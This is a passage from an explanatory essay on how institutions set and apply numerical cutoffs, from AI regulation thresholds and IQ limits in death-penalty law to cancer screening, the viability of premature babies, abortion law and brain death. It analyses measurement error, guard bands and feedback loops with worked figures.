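| The cost of building the product | A California AI bill, vetoed in 2024, used a training cost of $100 million | Before training, as an estimate |
| The product itself | US law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million | After building and testing the model |
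| Its impact | EU law puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users | After release |

They recommend starting with the measure that best fits the law's purpose. A legislature that wants to spare start-ups can count employees, but one that wants to prevent cyberattacks should test what models can do. Headcount would be a poor guide to danger, since a small company can build a very capable model, while a huge company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI.

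That first choice can change depending on when developers learn that the rules apply to them, whether experts agree on how to take the measurement, and whether an outsider can check it. Regulators can't expect a developer to follow rules about training data if it learns only after release that the rules apply. On the last point, Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI law that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and widespread non-compliance followed.

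The measures most closely tied to danger, such as test results and real-world impact, are the last to become available and the hardest to agree on. Bommasani and colleagues therefore think training compute works best as an easily applied first filter, if regulators use it at all.

### Errors near the line

Measurement error does the most harm near a cutoff, and in American death penalty law a few IQ points can decide whether a defendant may be executed. The Supreme Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disabilities in 2002 but left the states to decide who qualified. Florida denied this protection to anyone with an IQ score above 70. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Court struck down that rule, writing that "[i]ntellectual disability is a condition, not a number" (Congressional Research Service, *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause’s Ban on Executing the Intellectually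 Disabled*, 2026). States must allow for the test's error and let a defendant who scores 75 or below present other evidence about how well he copes with everyday life.

The five extra points are a guard band, a margin added to a cutoff to allow for measurement error. If a person's test scores vary around their true score with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which is roughly typical, the margin has the following effect.

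| True score | Chance of scoring 70 or below | Chance of scoring 75 or below |
|---|---|---|
| 68 | 79% | 99.7% |
| 70 | 50% | 98% |
| 73 | 12% | 79% |
| 76 | 1% | 34% |

With a strict cutoff of 70, a defendant whose true score is 68 has a 21% chance of losing his claim because of measurement error. The guard band almost eliminates that mistake, but it also admits most people with a true score of 73. That tradeoff is worthwhile here because wrongly admitting someone only leads to a longer hearing, while wrongly excluding someone may lead to an execution.

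Sports officials put the margin on the other side. Anti-doping laboratories report a violation only when a reading exceeds a "decision limit" that allows for measurement uncertainty, as *Measurement uncertainty in anti-doping quantitative analysis for prohibited threshold substances* (2012) describes. Suppose the legal maximum for a drug is 100 units, the standard error is 5, and the decision limit is 108. An athlete at exactly 100 has about a 5% chance of failing, compared with 50% without the margin. But an athlete at 105, who has broken the rule, has only a 27% chance of failing, compared with 84% without it. Officials who estimate a young migrant's age without a birth certificate must also choose which kind of error to make more likely, and so must AI developers whose tests cannot rule out a dangerous ability.

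A guard band makes sense when the law defines its cutoff by the true quantity, such as an athlete's actual drug level. Adding one to the bowel cancer cutoffs above would be a mistake. Those cutoffs came from comparing readings with outcomes, so they already account for measurement error, and a guard band would count it twice.

Repeating a test also reduces error, but then somebody has to decide how to combine the results. Joseph Smith, a prisoner in Alabama, had five IQ scores: 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. They average 74.6, but allowing for error, the lowest could mean a true score of 69. A federal district judge called it a close case, considered evidence about Smith's daily functioning and found him intellectually disabled. Alabama appealed, and suggested that courts could use the average, the median, the highest score, a composite or the overlap between the error ranges. The US Supreme Court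 dismissed the appeal in *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) without choosing a method. Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out that even the parties agreed there was no single right formula, while Justice Samuel Alito objected that the Court was leaving lower courts without workable rules. Both have a point, because psychologists do not agree on a method, but until a state picks one, an IQ of 70 is not really a bright line for anyone who has taken several tests.

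### Why the numbers are round

Nine of the 11 bowel cancer cutoffs that Ola and colleagues compared are multiples of five. The Flemish cutoff of 8.5 µg/g equals a round 50 nanograms per millilitre of the liquid in the type of kit used there. An IQ of 70 is exactly two standard deviations below the average of 100.

One reason is that the evidence is rarely precise enough to support anything finer. In the German study, a cutoff of 80 found 76% of cancers, but with only 54 cancers the true figure could be anywhere from 62% to 87%, which is too wide a range to justify choosing 83 over 80. Round numbers are also easier to remember, and they make natural Schelling points. Institutions also copy cutoffs from each other. *Optimizing the Fecal Immunochemical Test (FIT) Positivity Threshold* (Bray, Petropolis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nova Scotia halved its cutoff from 100 to 50 nanograms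 per millilitre in 2023, in line with British Columbia.

Rounding can still cause avoidable mistakes. *Faecal Immunochemical Testing to Detect Colorectal Cancer in Symptomatic Patients* covers about 6,000 patients. Raising the cutoff from 10 to 11 µg/g would have prevented 96 of their 1,352 false alarms without missing another cancer, though some of that gain may be luck and would not recur in another group of patients. Rounding does more harm when the round numbers are far apart. AI laws express training compute in powers of ten, so the next round number after 10²⁵ is ten times as large.

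An institution that has to round a cutoff can round it in the direction that risks the less serious mistake. The World Anti-Doping Agency rounds its decision limits up, in the athlete's favour, according to the Sports Integrity Initiative's *The trouble with Ostarine*.

### Between a hard line and open judgment

Florida's original rule was a hard line, because a score of 71 ended the case. Institutions can also set a cutoff that binds less strictly.

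| Design | What goes in | Who decides | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttable presumption | One measurement, plus any evidence that the affected party offers | An official, then a regulator or court if the party objects | The affected party must prove that the cutoff gives the wrong answer |
| Grey band | One measurement, plus fuller evidence for cases inside the band | An official applies the rule outside the band, and an expert or panel judges cases inside it | Inside the band, whichever side the rule names; in medicine, the doctor gathers the evidence |
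| Graded duties | One measurement with several cutoffs | An official who reads off the tier | The regulator must show that the party belongs in a higher tier |
| Cheap screen, then close assessment | A cheap measurement for everyone and an expensive one for those it flags | A technician or clerk first, then an expert | The institution must confirm the result before acting |
| Several criteria combined | Several measurements | Whoever applies the formula or checklist | Usually the side that wants the benefit or penalty must establish every criterion |

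The burden of proof is itself a cutoff on probability. Alabama requires a defendant to prove intellectual disability by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that it is more likely than not. By the cost formula, this 50% threshold is right only if the two possible mistakes are equally bad. Alabama's rule therefore gives equal weight to executing a disabled person and sparing someone who is not disabled, which few supporters of the constitutional ban would accept.

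A rebuttable presumption, which the EU's AI Act uses for training compute, is meant to correct over-inclusion, but it works only for those who can afford to object. If a duty would cost a small company $40,000 and a successful objection would cost $60,000, the company will comply even if it is certain to win. A large company facing a $5 million duty will object even with a 5% chance of winning, because that chance is worth $250,000, more than the objection would cost. A presumption also does nothing about under-inclusion unless the regulator can apply the rule to cases below the line, since companies the rule misses are unlikely to volunteer.

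Pauker and Kassirer's 1980 paper gives a way to find the edges of a grey band in the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower edge and treat at once above the upper one. A test is worth doing only between them, where its result could change the decision. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* shows that both edges follow from the original treatment threshold and the accuracy of the test.

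For example, the 10% threshold for a biopsy equals odds of 1 to 9. If a harmless test detects 40% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy men, a positive result multiplies a man's odds of cancer by 4 (0.4 / 0.1), and a negative result multiplies them by two-thirds (0.6 / 0.9). A man whose odds start below 1 to 36 (a risk of 2.7%) stays under the threshold even after a positive result, and one whose odds start above 1 to 6 (14.3%) stays over it even after a negative result. The band therefore runs from 2.7% to 14.3%. A more accurate test would widen it, and a risky or painful one would narrow it.

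Institutions often set the edges of a grey band by convention. Urologists call readings of 4 to 10 nanograms per millilitre on the blood test for prostate cancer a "gray zone", and *Stratified Analysis of Patients Within the PSA Gray Zone (4–10 ng/mL)* develops a model for sorting the men inside it. BAPM's guidance also has a grey band above its 22-week floor. A band that is too wide brings back the inconsistency the cutoff was supposed to prevent.

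Graded duties make each boundary less important. Suppose the full set of duties costs a company $10 million. If a single cutoff triggers all of them, a company that a regulator wrongly places just above it pays the full $10 million. If the duties are split into five equal steps, a mistake at one boundary costs the company $2 million. But more companies will be close to a boundary, and some consequences, such as execution, can't be divided into steps.

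A false alarm from a cheap screen leads only to a closer look, so the cutoff should be low. Misses are more serious because nobody reviews them. In the German data, 24 of the 54 people with cancer would have gone without a colonoscopy if the cutoff had been 120.

Screening may still be better than examining everyone. Vickers and colleagues compare the options by "net benefit", which is the number of cancers found minus the number of false alarms, with each false alarm weighted by how bad it is relative to a missed cancer. Suppose 10 of 100 men have aggressive prostate cancer, and missing a cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Biopsying all 100 men finds 10 cancers, but the 90 unnecessary biopsies cancel out that benefit. The test that detects 40% of cancers finds only 4, but it leads to just 9 unnecessary biopsies, which count as one cancer, so its net benefit is 3. If a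 miss is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, biopsying everyone is better, with a net benefit of about 5.3 against 3.5 for the test.

A rule that requires a case to meet several criteria can miss many of the cases it is meant to catch. Among 16,604 patients in *Combining faecal immunochemical testing with blood test results*, a stool reading of at least 2 µg/g identified 96% of those with bowel cancer. Requiring a high platelet count as well reduced false alarms from 16.5% of healthy patients to 7%, but cut the share of cancers found to 51%. Alabama's test for intellectual disability has three parts, covering IQ, daily functioning and onset before age 18. If a defendant who truly qualifies has a 90% chance of proving each part, and the chances are independent, he has a 73% chance of proving all three. If a rule instead accepts any one criterion, each added criterion creates another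 way to trigger a false alarm.

A weighted score avoids both problems by letting a strong result on one measure make up for a weak result on another. *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram* combines scans and blood tests into a single estimate of prostate cancer risk, and compares it with a fixed cutoff on one blood-based measure. At a biopsy threshold of 25%, the score avoided 44 biopsies, about 17 for every 100 patients, without missing any additional significant cancers. Raising the threshold to 30% avoided 21 more biopsies but missed 6 cancers. The main drawback is that a score is harder to check than a single number, because a patient can see whether a reading is above 10 but has to trust whoever chose the weights in a formula.

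## Viability: a cutoff that affects the outcomes used to justify it

The German bowel cancer study could compare cutoffs because everyone in it had a colonoscopy. Doctors cannot get the same kind of evidence about very premature babies. If they withhold intensive care from a baby born at 22 weeks, the baby dies, and nobody learns whether treatment would have worked. A limit on treatment therefore changes the survival figures that people later use to judge the limit.

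### How doctors date a pregnancy

Gestational age is the time since the first day of the mother's last menstrual period, which is usually about two weeks before conception. Full term is about 40 weeks. Doctors write 22 weeks and 3 days as 22+3. They call a baby periviable if it is born at about 20 to 25 weeks, when survival is possible but uncertain.

Few women know exactly when they conceived, so British hospitals offer a scan between 10+0 and 13+6 weeks and estimate the fetus's age from its length. Later scans rely on head size and are less accurate. BAPM puts the uncertainty at 6 to 7 days for a scan at 14 weeks and 12 to 14 days for one at 26 weeks. Pregnancies from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) are the exception, because the clinic knows the date of conception.

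If the early scan's errors follow a normal distribution, its 95% margin of five days corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.5 days. A baby recorded as 21+6 then has about a 35% chance of having reached the 22-week limit, and a baby recorded as 22+3 has about a 12% chance of being younger than 22 weeks.

BAPM adds no margin for error to its limit when an early scan has dated the pregnancy. If there was no such scan and the baby is probably past 22 weeks, BAPM favours treatment. Staff start helping the baby to breathe unless the baby is clearly younger than 22 weeks or weighs less than 350 grams.

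The recorded gestational age is a rough estimate, but doctors do not always treat it as one. *Between-Hospital Variation in Treatment and Outcomes in Extremely Preterm Infants* (Rysavy, Li and colleagues, 2015) found that American hospitals treated babies born in the last two days of week 22 or 23 significantly more often than babies born earlier in the same week. The paper suggests that doctors and families "round up" to the next week.

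### One group of survivors, four survival rates

In England and Wales in 2020 and 2021, 477 babies born at 22 weeks were alive when labour began, and 319 were born alive. Doctors gave survival-focused care to 183, neonatal units admitted 134, and 39 survived to leave neonatal care. The survival rate depends on which of the first four numbers is used as the denominator.

| Survivors as a share of | 22 weeks | 23 weeks | 24 weeks | 25 weeks | 26 weeks |
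|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babies alive at the onset of labour | 8% | 34% | 64% | 75% | 83% |
| Live births | 12% | 40% | 69% | 78% | 84% |
| Babies given survival-focused care | 21% | 42% | 69% | 78% | 85% |
| Babies admitted to a neonatal unit | 29% | 48% | 72% | 80% | 86% |

BAPM rounds the figures for 22 weeks to 8%, 10%, 20% and 30%. The choice of denominator makes little difference at 26 weeks, when doctors treat almost every baby, but at 22 weeks the highest figure is more than three times the lowest.

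BAPM recommends using the survival rate among live-born babies who received treatment when deciding whether to treat a newborn. This is sensible because including untreated babies would make treatment look less effective than it is. For comparisons between countries or periods, Smith, van Blankenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of national guidance on survival for babies born at 22 weeks’*, prefer to count every baby alive at the onset of labour, because hospitals disagree about what counts as a live birth.

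A treatment plan can affect how a birth is recorded. In one of BAPM's example cases, a baby for whom doctors had planned comfort care makes only brief reflex movements in the first minute. Under British guidance for such cases, the hospital does not register a live birth. After Britain began to allow treatment at 22 weeks, the share of babies alive at the onset of labour who were recorded as live births rose from 56% to 67%. Smith and colleagues think the new limit probably contributed to the rise.

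### The feedback loop

A limit on treatment can produce evidence in its own favour in the following way:

1. Few babies below a certain gestational age survive, so a professional body advises doctors not to treat them.
2. Doctors follow the advice, and the babies die.
3. Researchers record a survival rate at or near zero for that age.
4. Hospital staff get no practice in treating such small babies, so the few they do treat have a worse chance.
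5. At the next review, a committee looks at the survival figures and concludes that the limit is in the right place.

Rysavy and colleagues call this a "self-fulfilling" prognosis. It follows from simple arithmetic. All 658 untreated babies in their study died within 24 hours of birth, so every survivor came from the treated group:

survival among all live births = share treated × survival among those treated

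The table applies this to babies born at 22 weeks. The Australian row comes from *Geographic Variation in Active Perinatal Management and Outcomes for Extremely Preterm Infants* (Williams, Li and colleagues, 2026).

| Place and period | Share of live births treated | Survival if treated | Survival among all live births |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 US hospitals, 2006–2011 | 22% | 23% | 5% |
| England and Wales, 2018–2019 | 20% | 22% | 4% |
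| England and Wales, 2020–2021 | 57% | 21% | 12% |
| New South Wales, 2011–2019 | 3% | 0% | 0% |

A treated baby had almost the same chance of surviving in each of the first three rows. The overall survival rate in England and Wales nearly tripled because doctors treated more babies. The zero for New South Wales means very little, because doctors there treated only 5 of 197 babies. Even if each of the five had a 21% chance of surviving, there was a 31% chance that all of them would die. The state's latest guideline dated from 2006 and relied on data from births between 1998 and 2000.

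National guidelines show the same pattern. In 2024, among the ten countries that spend the largest share of their income on health care, eight advised comfort care by default at 22 weeks, the United States advised an individual assessment, and Japan advised intensive care. At 23 weeks only three recommended comfort care, and at 24 weeks none did. The Austrian, Swiss and Belgian guidelines listed a 22-week survival rate of 0%, while the Japanese guideline listed 60% to 80%. These rates support each country's advice, but they are also partly a result of it.

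### Evidence from hospitals and from changes in the limit

Differences between hospitals within one country are better evidence, because these hospitals have similar equipment and training. Rysavy and colleagues studied 4,987 babies born before 27 weeks in 24 American hospitals. Four hospitals treated no babies born at 22 weeks, while five treated every baby born at 22 weeks or later. After adjustment for birth weight, sex, steroid treatment and other factors, differences in treatment rates accounted for 78% of the variation in survival between hospitals at 22 and 23 weeks, 22% at 24 weeks, and essentially none at 25 and 26 weeks, when nearly every hospital treated every baby.

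The study does not show that all the untreated babies would have done as well as the treated ones. It also could not establish whether hospitals differed because of their policies or because of what parents wanted. Treatment rates explain only part of the difference in survival between hospitals, since adjusted survival ranged from 42% to 70% even among hospitals that treated every baby born at 24 weeks.

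A change in British guidance provided a test over time. In 2008 the British Association of Perinatal Medicine (BAPM) advised against resuscitating babies born before 23 weeks, partly because this was "standard practice", which is the circular reasoning in step 5. In October 2019 it allowed doctors to consider treatment from 22 weeks, after assessing the risk and talking to the parents.

Smith and colleagues compared the two years before 2020 with the two years after. Among babies alive at the onset of labour at 22 weeks, the share given survival-focused care rose from 11% to 38%, and the number of survivors rose from 13 to 39. Treatment rates at 23 and 24 weeks, where the advice had not changed in the same way, stayed about the same. The increase at 22 weeks began in mid-2019, while BAPM was still consulting on the new guidance.

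If doctors had previously been choosing the babies with the best chances, survival among treated babies should have fallen when they began treating more babies. It went from 22% to 21%, even though the later group included more babies under 500 grams and more from the first half of the week. This suggests that the old limit had excluded many babies with about the same chances as those already being treated. But the numbers are small, and better care before birth may have hidden a real decline. The share of admitted babies whose mothers had received steroids, which help a fetus's lungs mature, rose from 59% to 76%.

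The change also led to more deaths in intensive care. The number of babies who died after admission to a neonatal unit rose from 26 to 95, which is between two and three extra deaths for every extra survivor. Half of those who died in the later period had spent more than four days in the unit.

In the United States, the programme that trains delivery-room staff lowered its threshold from 23 to 22 weeks in 2015. Wolf, Yitayew and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. infant mortality, by gestational age, 2015–2023*, found that infant deaths then fell from 868 to 732 per 1,000 live births at 22 weeks and from 593 to 491 at 23 weeks. The rate did not change significantly at any other week. A general improvement in neonatal care would probably have helped babies born at 24 and 25 weeks too, so this pattern suggests that the decision to treat reduced deaths.

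Survival rates can also improve with practice. In Sweden, 10% of babies born at 22 weeks survived in 2004–2007, according to *Perinatal optimisation for periviable birth and outcomes*. In 2017–2019, 39% survived.

### Births at 21 weeks

The University of Iowa's hospital has treated babies born earlier than the limit that most countries now use. In December 2025, Hyland, Mat and colleagues reported in *Outcomes of Infants Born at 21 Weeks’ Gestational Age* on 22 babies born alive there at 21 weeks since 2010. Staff tried to resuscitate 17 of them. Six went home, one was still in hospital when the study ended, and ten died. The survivors weighed between 285 and 430 grams at birth. The three babies treated before 2020 all died, so every survivor was among the 14 treated later.

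Six out of 17 is 35%, but with so few babies the true survival rate could be from about 17% to 59%. The rate also depends on which births are counted. The hospital also recorded 230 stillbirths at 21 weeks. In 167 of these, doctors removed the fetus surgically, so in most cases no one was trying to save the baby. If the other 63 are added to the live births, the six survivors are 7% of the total. That figure is probably too low, since some of the 63 may have died before labour began.

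The study also suggests that there is a physical limit nearby. In one case, staff could not insert a breathing tube because the baby's mouth was too small for the instrument.

### Selection and disability

Doctors who defend a cautious limit have two good replies to this evidence. First, babies who receive treatment are not a random sample. Iowa did not offer resuscitation at 21 weeks to babies with serious malformations, and families who wanted comfort care received it. At 22 weeks, 41 of the 62 babies resuscitated there survived, but they were treated by a team with years of specialised experience. Transfers between hospitals also bias the sample, as Wolf and colleagues point out, because a baby has to survive its first hours to be transferred.

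Removing a limit does not guarantee that babies below it will survive. *Twenty-five-year trends in mortality and major morbidity among very low birth weight* describes a Saudi hospital that once also required a birth weight above 500 grams, so smaller babies born at 22 to 24 weeks "never entered the denominator". In 2019 the hospital began offering resuscitation to all babies born at 22 weeks or later. None of those born at 22 weeks survived, and only 6% of those born at 23 weeks did.

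The other reply is that survival is not the only outcome that matters. BAPM defines severe impairment as an IQ below 55, cerebral palsy that prevents a child from walking unaided, blindness, or profound hearing loss. Combining its impairment estimates with the survival rates for treated babies gives a rough overall risk.

| Week of birth | Survival with treatment | Survivors with severe impairment | Death or severe impairment |
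|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 21% | 1 in 3 | 86% |
| 23 | 42% | 1 in 4 | 68% |
| 24 | 69% | 1 in 5 | 45% |
| 25 | 78% | 1 in 9 | 30% |
| 26 | 85% | 1 in 12 | 22% |

The two sets of figures come from different groups of babies. The estimate for 22 weeks is especially weak because only 20 children born that early had a two-year follow-up in the British data, another effect of the old limit. The last column also counts survival with severe impairment as no better than death, a judgment many disabled people and their families would reject.

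The risk of disability therefore weakens the case for treatment at 22 weeks, but it does not remove the feedback loop. Parents cannot weigh that risk properly if most babies born at 22 weeks were never treated, because there is then little evidence of how treated babies fare.

### Three risk groups and a hard floor

BAPM's 2026 framework is meant to take account of more than gestation. Doctors start with the week of birth and adjust for the baby's sex, weight and health, whether it is a twin, whether the mother has received steroids, and whether the hospital has a neonatal intensive care unit. They then place the baby in one of three groups.

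| Group | Risk of death or severe impairment despite treatment | What doctors should do |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely high risk | More than 90% | Provide comfort care and not offer survival-focused care |
| High risk | 50% to 90% | Decide with the parents, guided by their wishes |
| Moderate risk | Less than 50% | Provide survival-focused care |

A working group set the two boundaries by consensus rather than calculation, but the formula for cutoffs shows how bad a miss would have to be, relative to a false alarm, to justify each one. Here a false alarm is intensive care that ends in death or severe impairment, and a miss is the loss of a baby who would have done well. Refusing treatment when the chance of a good outcome is below 10% makes sense if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and insisting on treatment above 50% makes sense if the two are equally bad. The middle group leaves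 room for parents whose own ratio is between one and nine. For example, a couple who think a miss is four times as bad would want treatment if the chance of a good outcome was at least 20%.

One of BAPM's example cases shows how a baby can move between risk groups. A woman goes into labour at 22 weeks and 3 days in a hospital without a neonatal intensive care unit. She conceived by IVF, so the date is certain. The baby is a girl with an estimated weight of 480 grams, and the mother has not had steroids. If the baby were born at once, her risk would be extremely high and doctors would provide comfort care.

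But there is no sign of infection, so doctors can use drugs to delay the birth. Because the parents want to try for survival, doctors give the mother steroids and move her to a hospital with an intensive care unit. Labour resumes two days later, at 22+5. Doctors now judge the baby's risk to be high rather than extremely high, and the parents choose survival-focused care. She weighs 490 grams at birth, and the team puts her on a ventilator and admits her to intensive care.

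A rule based on completed weeks would have treated this baby the same on both days. The framework does better because it accounts for the steroids and the transfer. But doctors provided both because they thought survival was possible, so a baby's risk group depends partly on how hard people have already tried to save it.

This matters most below 22+0, because BAPM puts every baby born before then in the extremely high-risk group, whatever the baby's other characteristics. It also advises against giving steroids before 22 weeks, because it considers the risk extremely high even with them. In Iowa, three of the seven babies who were still alive had received a full course of steroids, compared with none of the ten who died. The steroids may not explain the difference, since a mother has time for a full course only if labour is slow.

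A risk above 90% at 21 weeks is probably accurate for most British hospitals, because their staff have never treated babies born that early. The floor also keeps them from getting the experience that might lower the risk. The floor could still be the right policy, since Iowa's first three attempts all failed, and a country that wanted to learn what is possible at 21 weeks would have to put some babies through intensive care with very little hope. But a committee that defends the floor with British survival figures alone would be repeating the reasoning that kept the limit at 23 weeks until 2019.

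Smith and colleagues suspected that some hospitals had misread the 2019 guidance as permission to treat nearly all babies from 22 weeks, without first sorting them by risk. To correct this, BAPM's 2026 revision also states more firmly that many babies above that cutoff should receive comfort care.

### Viability in abortion law

Viability is also used as a limit on abortion. In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the US Supreme Court held that states could ban abortion once a fetus was viable, meaning able to live outside the womb, provided they made exceptions for the woman's life and health. The Court put viability at about 28 weeks, and possibly as early as 24.

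Justice Harry Blackmun, who wrote the opinion, had first drawn the line earlier, at the end of the first three months of pregnancy. Beck's *The Essential Holding of Casey* quotes Blackmun's 1972 memo to the other justices, in which he called that line "arbitrary" and said that viability was perhaps "equally arbitrary".

In *Colautti v. Franklin* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled that doctors had to judge viability case by case and that states could not define it by any single factor, such as weeks of gestation or fetal weight. Viability was therefore closer to a standard than to a bright line.

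In *Planned Parenthood of Southeastern Pa. v. Casey* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court dropped other parts of *Roe*'s scheme but kept viability as the cutoff. Three justices wrote that legislatures may draw arbitrary-looking lines without explanation, but courts "must justify the lines we draw". Viability had moved earlier in pregnancy since 1973, but the Court held that "no changes of fact have rendered viability more or less appropriate" as the dividing point. On this view, the date of viability could change without affecting the principle.

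The U.S. Supreme Court overruled both decisions in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), a case about a Mississippi law that banned most abortions after 15 weeks. Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion objected that viability depends on the quality of medical care and on where the woman is, neither of which is a characteristic of the fetus. Chief Justice John Roberts would also have abandoned the viability line, but without overruling *Roe* entirely. States may now set whatever limit they choose, including a total ban.

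Several states have chosen viability as the cutoff. Voters added it to the constitutions of Michigan in 2022, Ohio in 2023 and Arizona in 2024, and California has long used it by statute. Ohio's amendment defines a fetus as viable if it has a "significant likelihood of survival" with "reasonable measures", while Michigan's definition refers to survival without "extraordinary medical measures".

These definitions leave a lot to the doctor's judgment. In England and Wales, about 42% of treated babies born at 23 weeks survive, and doctors could disagree about whether that is a significant likelihood. These babies all need intensive care, which one doctor might call reasonable and another extraordinary. The same fetus could therefore be viable under Ohio's definition but not under Michigan's.

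New York avoids much of this difficulty by allowing abortion up to 24 weeks, and later if the fetus is not viable or the woman's life or health is at risk. Britain's Abortion Act 1967, as amended in 1990, also allows abortion on broad grounds up to 24 weeks, and allows later abortions for grave risks to the woman or serious fetal disability. Before 1990, the effective limit was 28 weeks, the age at which a 1929 law presumed that a fetus could be born alive.

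Britain's legal and medical limits now overlap. In another of BAPM's examples, a woman in labour at 23 weeks and 6 days with a healthy, well-grown baby asks for comfort care because she fears severe disability. Doctors should recommend survival-focused care, since the risk is only moderate, but they should also tell her that she can still legally end the pregnancy until 24 weeks. Both positions can hold because the medical limit concerns the care of a baby about to be born, while the legal one concerns whether a woman must continue a pregnancy. But the overlap shows that the legal limit no longer marks the earliest age at which a baby can survive.

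### Is viability a moral boundary?

The best argument for viability separates ending a pregnancy from ending the life of the fetus, though abortion usually does both. Before viability, ending the pregnancy also ends the fetus's life. After viability, a doctor could in principle end the pregnancy by delivering a living baby. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe argued in 1973 that a woman's right to control her body does not include a further right to make sure that the fetus dies. On this argument, viability matters even if the fetus gains no new moral status at that point, because its interests and the woman's no longer conflict completely.

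Viability can also be defended as a compromise. Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan, dissenting in *Dobbs*, described the line as a balance of the kind courts often strike when values compete. It gives a woman months to decide and allows the state to protect the fetus after that.

Alito's objection about technology and place is strong if viability is supposed to mark the moment when a fetus begins to matter morally. At 22 weeks, two-thirds of the babies that Iowa resuscitates survive, while hospitals in New South Wales hardly ever tried to resuscitate them. A fetus does not gain moral value because its mother travels from Sydney to Iowa. The feedback loop makes the problem worse, because a hospital that never treats babies at 22 weeks helps make them non-viable.

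The objection is much weaker against Tribe's version. What people owe each other often depends on what is possible. A bystander has a duty to throw a drowning swimmer a rope only if they have one, although the swimmer's life is worth the same either way. Someone who accepts Tribe's argument should expect the line to move when medicine improves.

A more serious difficulty is that early delivery is mostly a theoretical alternative to abortion. Beck (2021), in a brief to the Supreme Court in *Dobbs*, answered Tribe that a pregnant woman cannot hand a viable fetus over to other people to care for. Doctors will not deliver a healthy fetus at 24 weeks just because the woman no longer wants to be pregnant, since about 31% of treated babies born then die and a fifth of the survivors have severe impairments. In practice, a ban after viability requires her to stay pregnant for up to 16 more weeks.

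Defenders of the viability cutoff can reply that the woman has already had a fair chance to decide. That may be true, but this argument is about time, so it would support a fixed limit at whatever week gives women long enough to decide. Beck argues that limits earlier than viability would give them enough time. But the detailed scan that reveals many serious abnormalities usually takes place at around 20 weeks, so a 15-week limit would come too early for women who learn of an abnormality from that scan.

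Viability is also a matter of degree, even within a single hospital. Survival among treated babies in England and Wales rises from 21% at 22 weeks to 42% at 23 weeks and 69% at 24 weeks, and Tribe's argument does not settle how likely survival has to be. One possible defence of the British limit is that 24 weeks is about when a treated baby becomes more likely than not to survive without severe impairment. But "more likely than not" is a chosen threshold, and the week at which babies reach it will change if treatment improves.

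Justice Sandra Day O'Connor warned in 1983 that *Roe* was "on a collision course with itself", because medical progress would keep moving viability earlier in pregnancy. Nine years later she helped write the opinion that preserved *Roe*. If an artificial womb could one day sustain a fetus from 12 weeks, a viability rule might permit a ban from that point, although the technology would also allow women to end a pregnancy without ending the fetus's life. Michigan's wording would delay such a change, since an artificial womb would presumably count as an extraordinary measure until hospitals used it routinely.

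## Brain death: a legal definition and the tests that stand in for it

New technology has also complicated the legal definition of death. Until the 1950s, a person was considered dead when heartbeat and breathing had stopped for good. Nobody had to ask whether the heart or the brain mattered more, because when one failed the other soon followed. The mechanical ventilator changed this by pushing air into the lungs of patients who will never wake or breathe on their own again, so that their hearts can go on beating.

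### Why the law needs a moment of death

Dying is a process in which organs fail at different times. Muramoto, in *Ethical Controversy Surrounding the Revision of the Uniform Determination of Death Act*, argues that death looks like a single moment only because that is convenient for law and society. Fitzsimmons, Drabiak and Shetty (2025), in *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis*, list constitutional rights, wills, marriage, insurance payments and inheritance among the things that depend on the moment of death. If a married couple die of injuries from the same crash, the order of their deaths can decide which family inherits.

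Criminal law also needs a line between life and death. Suppose a gunman shoots a man in the head, the man's brain stops working, and a surgeon removes his heart while it is still beating. The gunman's lawyer can blame the surgeon for the death unless the man was already dead when his heart was removed.

Transplant surgeons follow the "dead donor rule", an ethical norm against taking vital organs from a living person. Organs stay healthiest if blood flows through them until the surgeon removes them, so the most useful donors are people who are legally dead but whose hearts still beat. Whether a patient is legally dead matters less for ending treatment, because a family can agree to switch off a living patient's ventilator. It matters more if the family refuses, since doctors have no general duty to treat a dead body.

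### From the Harvard criteria to the Uniform Act

In 1968, a year after the first heart transplant, a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed a way to diagnose "irreversible coma". According to Gaisser's *Valuing the Voiceless* (2025), the patient had to show no response even to pain, no movement or breathing, and no reflexes. The committee recommended an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity, but did not require it. It warned that extreme cold and sedative drugs could mimic the condition. The bioethicist Robert Truog has complained that the committee never explained why a patient in this state was dead.

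Kansas and then some other states put the criteria into law, so a patient could be legally dead in one state and alive in another. A presidential commission then helped write the Uniform Determination of Death Act, which defines death as either the irreversible loss of circulation and breathing or the "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". Doctors must follow "accepted medical standards" in deciding whether a patient meets either condition. According to Muramoto, 36 states adopted the Act, and the rest have similar statutes or court decisions.

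The commission counted these patients as dead because it held that the brain integrates the body's organs into a single organism, and that without the brain the other organs would also fail, typically within several days.

Bernat (2023), in *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act*, explains that the commission separated brain functions, such as breathing and reflexes, from the activity of isolated cells. For brain death, the functions had to stop, but some cells could still be alive.

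The Act left the tests to doctors so that they could improve them without waiting for legislators. But it did not ensure that the tests would measure what the definition required.

### A determination, step by step

American doctors now work from a guideline that the American Academy of Neurology (AAN) and three other medical societies issued in October 2023. The evidence was too weak to settle most questions, so the panel relied on expert consensus, as the American Academy of Neurology's *New Guidance Issued on the Determination of Brain Death* (2023) acknowledges. The checklist published with the guideline by the American Academy of Neurology (2023) sets out the steps:

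1. **Cause.** The doctor identifies a catastrophic, permanent brain injury of a kind known to lead to brain death, and confirms that brain scans fit it.
2. **Waiting.** After an injury from lack of oxygen, the doctor waits at least 24 hours, or 48 for a child under two.
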